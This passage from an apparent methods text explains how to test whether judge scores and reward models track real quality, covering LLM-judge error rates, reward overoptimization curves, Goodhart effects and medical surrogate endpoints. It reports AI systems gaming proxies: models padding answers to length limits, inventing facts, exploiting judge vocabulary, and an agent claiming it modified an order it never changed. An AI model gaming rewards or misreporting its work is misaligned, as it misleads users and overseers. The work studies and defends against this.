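*GAUGE* groups pairs by the difference in reward, which a team doesn't know when it makes its choice. The team sees only the difference in judge scores, so it needs the error rate at each score gap, as in the translation work by Kocmi and colleagues. The published figures for the 25 agents are enough to calculate these rates. The published scores rank the agents slightly differently from Claude Opus 4.8. The table below leaves out six pairs that tie on score or reward at two decimal places.

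| Gap in average judge score | Pairs | Pairs in the wrong order | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 41 | 18 | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 35 | 6 | 17% |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 55 | 8 | 15% |
| 1 or more | 163 | 0 | 0% |

A lead of less than a quarter of a point is almost useless for telling which agent completed more tasks, but a lead of a full point always identified the right one. Between those sizes, a larger lead was hardly more reliable. All eight errors in the third row put an OpenAI agent above a Claude agent that completed more tasks. Bodhwani and colleagues suspect that the judges like the OpenAI agents' style, and such a preference doesn't shrink as the gap grows. As with BLEU, comparing unrelated systems is riskier than comparing versions of one system. A team that only compares versions of its own agent should therefore build the table from versions of that agent.

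Such a report should give the number of pairs in each row and an interval based on resampling agents rather than pairs, because the 300 pairs formed from 25 agents are not independent. It should also give the typical difference in gold quality among the wrongly ordered pairs, to show how serious the errors are.

The team can then decline to rank pairs whose score gap is within sampling noise. In *GAUGE*, this cut the error on near-equal pairs to 14.8%, but the judge then ranked only 31 to 49% of them. For the rest, the team could run more tasks with verifiable outcomes or choose the cheaper agent.

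Comparisons of training methods must also allow for chance, because the same method can produce a better or worse model each time it is run. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 image generators with the same recipe and different random seeds. The models' FID scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, and retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from one model did. Dufour and colleagues recommend treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. This threshold is lenient, because 1.3% is the standard deviation for a single training run. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so a gap would have to exceed roughly 3.5% to be significant at the usual 5% level.

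### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

The judge in *GAUGE* had instructions to check whether the agent followed policy and resolved the task. Companies often validate their judges against customer satisfaction instead, and Bodhwani and colleagues also tested whether satisfaction tracks task success. Three people rated satisfaction in 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes. Forty conversations scored at least 5 out of 7, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%), nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate across all 150. Success did not rise with satisfaction at any point on the scale, and the correlation between them was −0.147.

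In one conversation, a customer asked to change all pending T-shirt orders to a different style. The agent said it had done so, but it never modified one of the orders. Human raters gave the conversation 5.5 on average, and the judge gave it 7 out of 7, so access to the agent's actions doesn't always reveal a failure. Across all conversations, though, the judge did much better than satisfaction. Only 20.0% of the conversations it rated highly had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations.

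The finding about satisfaction has two limits. With only 40 satisfied conversations, the 95% interval for their failure rate runs from about 42 to 73%, so satisfaction could still be weakly informative. The instructions also told raters to judge how the service felt, and noted that service can feel great even when the agent doesn't solve the problem. Customers who later check their orders might give different ratings. Even so, language models' ratings correlated with these human ratings at about 0.83 to 0.85, so a judge could closely match human satisfaction ratings and still be useless for predicting success.

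In a further experiment, Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately degraded one agent. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations, some of which limited its output length, its number of steps or the errors it could make before the run ended. Average reward fell from 0.66 for the good configurations to 0.05 for the degraded ones, and the judge's average score fell from 0.54 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human satisfaction fell only from about 3.8 to 3.3 out of 7. One configuration with a step limit completed no tasks but had the second-highest human rating of the 12.

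The experiment was meant to have three levels of quality, but the middle one had an average reward of 0.64, almost the same as the top. It therefore compares working agents with broken ones and can't show whether the judge tracks smaller drops in quality.

### Which use needs which shape

| Use | Where the curve must rise | Effect of a plateau there |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed alarm threshold | Across the cut | Missed failures or false alarms |
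| Ranking candidates | Over the range the candidates occupy | Ties |
| Estimating severity | Over the whole range to be estimated, at a known rate | No estimate possible |
| Training target | From current scores to well beyond them | No further improvement in quality |

An alarm only needs to separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones near its threshold. In the degradation experiment, the highest average judge score for a broken agent was 2.70 and the lowest for a working one was 4.07, so a threshold of 3.5 would have caught all four broken agents with no false alarms. The judge scored a broken agent that completed 20% of its tasks below one that completed none, but this error doesn't affect the alarm because both scores are below the threshold.

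The alarm needs testing on the kinds of failures that will occur in use. For these broken agents, whether a conversation ended normally was as good a signal as the judge, and it takes no effort to record. But in the main test, 96.5% of failed conversations also ended normally. Score shifts that leave a ranking mostly intact can also change which agents pass a fixed threshold. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents by 0.75 points more than GPT-5.5 did, which could lift a poor agent over the threshold.

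Ranking candidates requires a curve that rises over the range they occupy, and the rise has to be large compared with the noise. Estimating severity is more demanding because it requires converting the score back into an amount of damage. A rubric signal that drops once and then stays flat, like ordering calibration in the earlier example, can't be converted this way.

A proxy metric used as a training target needs to track real quality over a wider range of scores than one used for other purposes, because training pushes scores beyond those in the tester's sample. For example, tuning a customer-service agent for satisfaction might raise its ratings without helping it complete more tasks.

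### Plateaus and reversals

If two candidates are on a plateau, the score doesn't show which is better. Choosing the higher score is then no worse on average than choosing at random, and the team can decide by cost or speed. On a reversal, choosing the higher score is worse than choosing at random because the score favors the worse candidate, so the team would do better to ignore it.

There are also two kinds of plateau, which need different remedies. In the first, the score stops rising while quality keeps improving, as when a judge gives full marks to every competent answer. The remedy is a harder test or a finer scale. In the second, quality levels off but the score continues to rise. A sensible response is to treat all scores above the start of the plateau as equal, so that nobody works to raise scores without any benefit. The second kind is risky in a training target, because the model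 is still rewarded for raising its score and may do so in ways that reduce some other quality that nobody is measuring.

### The case against requiring a rise everywhere

There are two good reasons not to require a rising curve over the whole range. First, choosing the worse of two nearly equal candidates loses little quality. In *GAUGE*, the judge chose the worse agent in 31% of close pairs, but each of these errors lost less than 10 percentage points of success, so the average loss per close pair was below about 3 points. Second, proving that every step of the curve rises can take thousands of graded cases per bin, and much of that effort would go to ranges where nobody makes a decision.

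Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, point out that human ratings are unbiased but noisy, whereas automatic metrics are biased but vary little. When two translation systems are close in quality, or there are few human ratings, a metric can pick the better system more often than human evaluation does. Deutsch and colleagues add that many small gains on an imperfect metric can still produce better systems over time, even if some of the gains aren't real.

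These arguments are convincing for alarms and for occasional choices between similar products. They are weaker when the errors are all in the same direction, as with the eight OpenAI agents ranked above better Claude agents, because small losses then accumulate over repeated choices. They also depend on the decision range staying the same. As candidates improve, a score that worked for last year's systems may be flat for this year's, as CMMD was for the more realistic images. The arguments mostly fail for a training target, because optimization can find a flaw in a range that the tester had reason to ignore.

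It is reasonable to require the curve to rise across the range in which decisions are made, plus a margin for how far the candidates are likely to move before the next test. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the full audit when the judge, the simulated customer or the pool of candidates changes, or when the candidates become nearly equal, rather than on a fixed schedule.

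## Testing a reward model while it is being optimized

Training a system on a proxy keeps shifting the decision range, because it raises the scores and produces outputs that earlier samples didn't contain. Testers therefore have to measure quality repeatedly during training. The dose in this test is optimization pressure, which is how hard the developers have pushed the system toward high proxy scores. Typically, real quality rises at first and then levels off or falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Optimizing past the point where quality begins to fall is called overoptimization.

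### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, answer A beats answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only differences between scores matter.

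Developers can apply optimization pressure by selection or by training. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

KL divergence measures how far either method has moved the system's outputs from where they started. It is the average, over the optimized system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, suppose a model comes to produce only answers that together had a 1.8% chance at the start, and keeps their relative frequencies. Each is then about 55 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is log 55, or 4 nats. For best-of-n, the formula (strictly speaking, an upper bound) is

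KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0 for n = 1 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

### Running the test

The tester holds out prompts from the training of both the reward model and the system. The system answers these prompts at each level of optimization pressure, and the tester records the average proxy and gold scores. With reinforcement learning, the levels are checkpoints saved during training.

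With best-of-n, one pool of N answers per prompt is enough to estimate the expected gold score for every n up to N. The tester sorts the pool by proxy score, lowest first. The answer in position i has the highest proxy score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible sets of n answers, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected gold score for each n is the sum of the answers' gold scores, each weighted by the share of sets in which that answer ranks highest. Suppose four answers, in order of proxy score, have gold scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The expected gold score is 0.425 for n = 1, 0.483 for n = 2, 0.375 for n = 3 and 0.2 for n = 4. The estimate for n = 4 depends on a single answer, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest n of interest.

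Proxy and gold scores need a common scale. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average score of the starting models' outputs from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It is best to plot both curves and not just the gap between them, because a harmless constant offset also produces a gap, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out.

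### The founding experiment

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first careful measurement of these curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The main obstacle was the cost of human ratings, since fitting a curve takes many of them, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

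The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted the curves well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts the improvement. The coefficients differ between methods and proxies.

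Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well, but they had already seen the later data when they chose it. It also can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They tried alternatives without this flaw, but those predicted worse or needed an extra parameter.

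Larger proxies had smaller β, so quality took longer to decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Switching to a language model with 6 billion parameters made surprisingly little difference. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

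### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL (nats) | n, approximately | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
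| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Few teams would draw 24 million answers to a prompt, so best-of-n with this proxy is unlikely to push answer quality below its starting level. Training has no similar practical limit on how far it optimizes the proxy.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). At this peak, the gain is β times d. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak and about 7.4 times its KL divergence. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats and returns to its starting value at about 55 nats.

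### Why KL cannot compare methods

In such figures, the gold score peaks at a higher KL divergence for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer, because KL divergence grows at very different rates in the two methods. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The gold score's improvement and later decline both took a much larger KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n.

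Very different changes to a model can also produce the same KL divergence. A model that switches from "do not" to "don't" throughout has moved away from its starting distribution without becoming better or worse. A small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. KL is therefore a good measure of dose for comparing stages of one method, but not for telling which of two methods has optimized harder.

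The proxy score is a useful second axis because both methods optimize it. The gold curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak. This axis is only suitable for comparing methods that optimize the same proxy, since a point on one reward model's scale may not equal a point on another's.

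### What ordinary noise can explain

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and random error is the simplest. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. The average quality at a proxy score s is then

μ + (s − μ − ν) × σ² / (σ² + τ²),

where quality has mean μ and variance σ², and the error has mean ν and variance τ². If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. The other half is luck. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but quality keeps rising with the score.

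Gao and colleagues prove approximately the same result for an error that is not normally distributed but stays within narrow bounds. If the error never strays from its mean by more than one standard deviation of quality, the curve has to rise. With wider bounds, it can fall. Suppose the error is always either 5 standard deviations up or 5 down. A score just below the middle then usually belongs to an excellent output with a negative error, and a score just above it to a terrible output with a positive error, so quality falls steeply between the two.

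Modest independent noise can't fully explain their results, because their gold scores fell. They attribute the fall mainly to optimization producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. On this reading, β mostly reflects the proxy's failures on such answers, while noise makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score from the start.

### Heavy-tailed errors

As with cutoffs, noise is far more dangerous when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true quality stays no better than at the start.

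A system can raise its average score by producing a few outputs with absurdly high scores. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. In both cases at least 99% of the outputs are unchanged. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard in training, therefore does almost nothing to prevent this.

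Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models' errors are like that by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open models. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts that one of the models overrated. Producing the best of these texts in 1% of responses would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are fairly reassuring, although they cover only two small models and one search method.

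Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit. In the OpenAI experiment, however, true quality fell. They conclude that the errors there probably depended on quality, but acknowledge that the errors of OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails.

One of their examples shows how little a proxy's error has to depend on quality for selection to fail. Quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for outputs of quality below −1 or above 1, and for those in between it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The average score at each level of quality is therefore exactly right, so the proxy would pass a test on graded levels of quality. It would still fail under selection, because outputs scoring above 1 have an average quality of about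 0.74, while those scoring above 4 average about 0.32. Nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

### Overoptimization and falling below the start

A gold score that has passed its peak may still be well above its starting level, and Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking only when the score falls below that level. In the table above, overoptimization begins at 4 nats, but reward hacking in this sense begins only at 16. Developers need the peak to decide when to stop training, and the starting level to decide whether to release the optimized system or the original.

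Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, if proxy and true reward have a correlation of r across the base system's behavior, the true reward can't have fallen as long as

(gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations) ≥ √((1 − r²) × χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the base system that penalizes newly common behavior much more heavily than KL does. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If proxy scores are normal and r is 0.8, the condition holds up to about n = 20 and fails beyond that. A correlation that most people would find impressive therefore guarantees very little optimization.

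The guarantee is a worst case, so most proxies will do better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that trains a system to do well in this worst case, under the least favorable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The method makes sense when a failure would be serious, but it still requires an estimate of r.

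Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model on a small reward model and measured the outcome with a larger one. Without any penalty, the larger model's score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, it rose to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Choosing those settings required the larger model's score, so a team that had to guess them might not match these results.

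### The same shape without a reward model

Some training methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO and two related methods still overoptimize, even though they have no separate score to exploit. The experiments used a summarization task, models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

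Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. With loose constraints, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, so training on all of it, as is normal, would have produced a worse model.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula with a constant added, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a win rate that rises to a single peak and then falls, but they don't establish which formula is right. Rafailov and colleagues also found that training loss and accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to win rate within a given model size, so a team can't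 use either to find the peak.

### How much optimization the data can support

If a larger set of comparisons makes a better proxy, it should also support more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget in nats, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in quality is at most

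σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The best of m normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average. A KL budget of K nats allows a choice among about e^K answers, so the best is about σ√(2K) above the average. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about any others. The smaller of these two numbers of answers, e^K and 2pM, limits the possible improvement. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise a KL budget near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one allows extra optimization that the data can't guide.

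They tested the part of the law that concerns M, the number of comparisons used for training. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

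The evidence that returns diminish sharply is convincing. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by less than 3%. The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, neither √(log M) nor log M fitted significantly better, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. The square root fitted significantly better only for the larger proxies. The advice on budgets is also hard to apply, because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 8.0 if it is 0.01. Because the law sets a ceiling, it doesn't predict how far quality falls when a team exceeds the budget. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a model.

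### When the gold score levels off

The fall in the OpenAI experiment came without a KL penalty. With a typical penalty, quality may level off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues trained language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, and used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising.

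They summarize such runs with a capture index,

1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score),

with both gains in standard deviations. It is 0 if all of the proxy's gain is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if quality has fallen. By the end of training, the index averaged 0.41 to 0.66 in the four combinations of model and proxy. An average over a whole run understates how wasteful the late stages are. In the run that peaked at step 370, the index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600, and nearly all of the proxy's gain after the plateau was empty.

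A flat average can also hide a change for the worse. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Models trained against one proxy invented details in 97 to 100% of cases, up from 83 to 95% before training. Models trained against the other proxy did so much less often, but they now left 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Both proxies were poor at checking facts, and each had rewarded a different way of seeming helpful. A tester who finds a plateau should therefore read some outputs, or plot separate gold curves for different kinds of prompt.

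### Recent cases of falling accuracy

The clearest recent drops in real quality involve hand-written rewards. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a deliberately superficial proxy that counted legal citations, legal jargon and words. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The drop in the gold measure seems to come from missing answers rather than worse legal reasoning. Before training, the model gave a readable answer to 90.0% of the questions, and 55.6% of those answers were right. Afterward it answered only 10.9%, and 65.7% of those answers were right, though that figure is based on about 35 answers. The model had learned to write until it reached the limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), and the answer was supposed to come at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell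 whether it had also become less willing to commit to an answer. Letting it write for longer would settle the question.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report on reinforcement learning, describes an agent whose training reward and exact-match accuracy on held-out questions rose together early in training. Accuracy then fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward held at about 0.50. The collapse recurred after the team doubled the length limit, so the limit was not the cause. The report attributes the failure to how the reward scored behavior that merely looked thorough and well grounded.

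Selecting among answers and revising prompts can cause the same problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as best-of-n drew more answers. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. The revision didn't change any model weights, so a team that tests only retrained models would have missed the problem.

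### Choosing a stopping point

The gold curve is usually flat near its peak, so stopping a little early loses almost none of the gold score. In the worked example, n = 25 achieves 94% of the gain at n = 147 with about a sixth of the sampling. A sensible rule is to use the lowest optimization pressure at which the gold score is within a small, preset margin of its maximum. Going past the peak does more harm than the drop in gold score indicates, because the outputs there are least like the data the proxy and gold model were trained on.

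The highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck, so Wang and colleagues smooth the curve before locating the peak. The tester should also remeasure quality at the chosen point on fresh prompts before reporting it. If the gold score has influenced training, it is no longer a neutral measure, and the tester needs a different one. Wang and colleagues switched to independent judge models when they used the gold score in part of the training reward.

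In principle, a team can predict the peak before reaching it, because two measurements are enough to solve for α and β. Gains of 0.75 at d = 1 and 0.9375 at d = 1.5 give α = 1 and β = 0.25, which puts the peak at n = 147. But if noise raises the second measurement to 0.98, the predicted peak moves to about n = 1,040. The formulas are therefore useful for planning which levels to test, but they are a poor substitute for running the tests.

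In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, a procedure that uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the best n for best-of-n. It relies on their theorem that the gold curve for best-of-n has at most one turning point. They claim this holds for any bounded measure of quality, but it also seems to require that average quality has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises.

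Quality can fall and then recover as n increases in best-of-n sampling. Suppose outputs are good if their proxy score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is then 9% at n = 1, 71% at n = 25, 10% at n = 1,000 and nearly 100% at n = 100,000. Such proxies are probably uncommon. A more worrying possibility is that quality rises over every n tested and falls at the next one, so a team shouldn't use more optimization pressure than it has tested.

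A KL penalty has roughly the same effect as early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score settle sooner but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Other remedies change the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* adds a penalty for unusual answers, and accuracy then kept improving as n grew. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a regularized version of best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, but also that the ordinary version is already optimal for win rate if n is tuned well.

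A team can collect new comparisons on the optimized model's outputs and retrain the proxy. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a reinforcement learning run into k of these rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it. More comparisons also reduce waste at a fixed level of optimization pressure. For best-of-64, Wang and colleagues found that the capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 with 80,000.

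### How far a synthetic gold model can stand in for people

Nearly all of these curves use a model as the gold measure, so the proxy and the gold measure may share mistakes, as discussed earlier. Optimization makes this problem more serious because it selects for answers that the proxy overrates, and a related gold model may overrate them too. The OpenAI paper gives a small example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The proxy's choice among 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so the extra optimization had helped by the gold model's standard.

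Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, but not between the gold model and what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a language model directly on their "true" reward model because they found that, with enough optimization, the language model could exploit it too.

Using several gold models helps somewhat. The two gold models in Wang and colleagues' study ranked the same answer higher in 91.4% of test pairs, and judges from unrelated model families agreed with their average in 85 to 87%. But the study had no human participants, and agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee agreement on heavily optimized ones.

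A synthetic gold model is good enough for studying the general shape of the curve, comparing proxies cheaply and deciding which levels of optimization pressure people should evaluate. It probably makes optimization look safer than it is, because it misses some of the same problems the proxy misses. A fall in its score is therefore a strong warning, but a continued rise is weaker evidence that people would see an improvement.

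A team that wants to rely on the stopping point should have people compare outputs from that point with outputs from the start and from optimization levels just below and well above it. At a one-sided 5% level with 80% power, detecting a true preference rate of 60% takes about 150 independent comparisons, and detecting one of 55% takes about 620. Collecting that many is expensive for every checkpoint but practical for three or four.

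## Testing whether a change in the proxy brings a change in the outcome

A team can raise a proxy score by optimizing against a reward model, or by changing the training data, the system's instructions or its length limit. Each time, it needs to know whether the work improved along with the score. Medicine has studied this question longest. A trial that waits for deaths or kidney failure can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20 to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

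Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) report in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that in one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in roughly half the time. But a treatment might delay relapse without lengthening life. To check for this, statisticians compare many treatments, using the size of each treatment's effect on the surrogate as the dose and the size of its effect on the outcome as the response.

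### Prentice's criteria

The first formal definition came from the statistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He proposed calling a measurement a surrogate only if a test of the treatment's effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments*, restate his criteria as four conditions:

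- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Investigators test it with a regression,

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × surrogate,

where treatment is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. If the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment, b is zero.

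Suppose a cancer drug raises the share of patients whose tumors shrink from 40% to 60%. With or without the drug, 10% of patients whose tumors shrink die, compared with 30% of the rest. Deaths then fall from 22% to 18%, and tumor shrinkage explains the whole drop. But if the drug's toxicity also raises every treated patient's risk of death by 3 percentage points, deaths fall only to 21%. The regression would give a b of 3 points, and a trial that measured only tumor shrinkage would overstate the benefit fourfold.

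MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, list several weaknesses of this test. A study can reject a surrogate by finding that b differs from zero, but it can't prove that b is exactly zero, and a small study will often miss a real difference. The test also ignores other causes of both the surrogate and the outcome. Randomization makes the treated and untreated groups comparable at the start, but treated and untreated patients who later reach the same surrogate value may still differ. If a drug shrinks tumors mainly in the healthier patients who would otherwise not have responded, the remaining non-responders are sicker than those in the control group. The drug will then look harmful among non-responders even if it harms nobody. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*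 notes more generally that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is not the same as controlling that value by experiment.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

Most researchers now examine two associations separately. Individual-level association means that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. Trial-level association means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Any group of patients can provide evidence of individual-level association, but testing trial-level association requires several randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

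A proxy can predict individual patients' outcomes but be a poor guide to a treatment's effect, as in breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. The proxy there is pathological complete response, which means that the surgeon's samples contain no remaining invasive cancer. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet the extent to which a treatment raised the response rate explained about 3% of the variation in how well it prevented relapse and death (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25). Critics objected that there were only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several types of cancer. Buyse and colleagues reply that these limitations don't justify relying on the individual-level association instead.

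They give three reasons why the two can differ. The treatment may affect survival directly, as with the toxic drug above. A third factor may produce the individual-level association. For example, slow-growing cancers might both respond well and rarely return. Doctors may also act on the surrogate by giving stronger drugs after surgery to patients without a complete response. Those patients may then survive as long as the others, so a treatment with a lower response rate may lead to the same survival. A company that sends low-scoring answers to a human editor creates the same problem for a judge score, because the edited answers may be as good as the others.

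For AI systems, the individual level is usually a single answer, and a change to the system corresponds to a treatment. A reliability diagram shows whether higher-scoring answers are better, but not whether a change that raises the average score improves the answers.

### The regression of effects on effects

To test trial-level association, the statistician plots one point per trial and fits a line:

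effect on outcome = intercept + slope × effect on surrogate.

The slope is the expected gain in the outcome for each unit of gain in the surrogate. The intercept is the expected effect on the outcome when a treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains. *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?* (Baechle, Scherler and colleagues, 2022) uses criteria by Daniels and Hughes, which require a nonzero slope, an intercept of zero and a correlation of 1. The relation need not be a straight line. MacCormick and colleagues describe the ideal as a monotone relation with little scatter, which makes the method a dose-response test across treatments.

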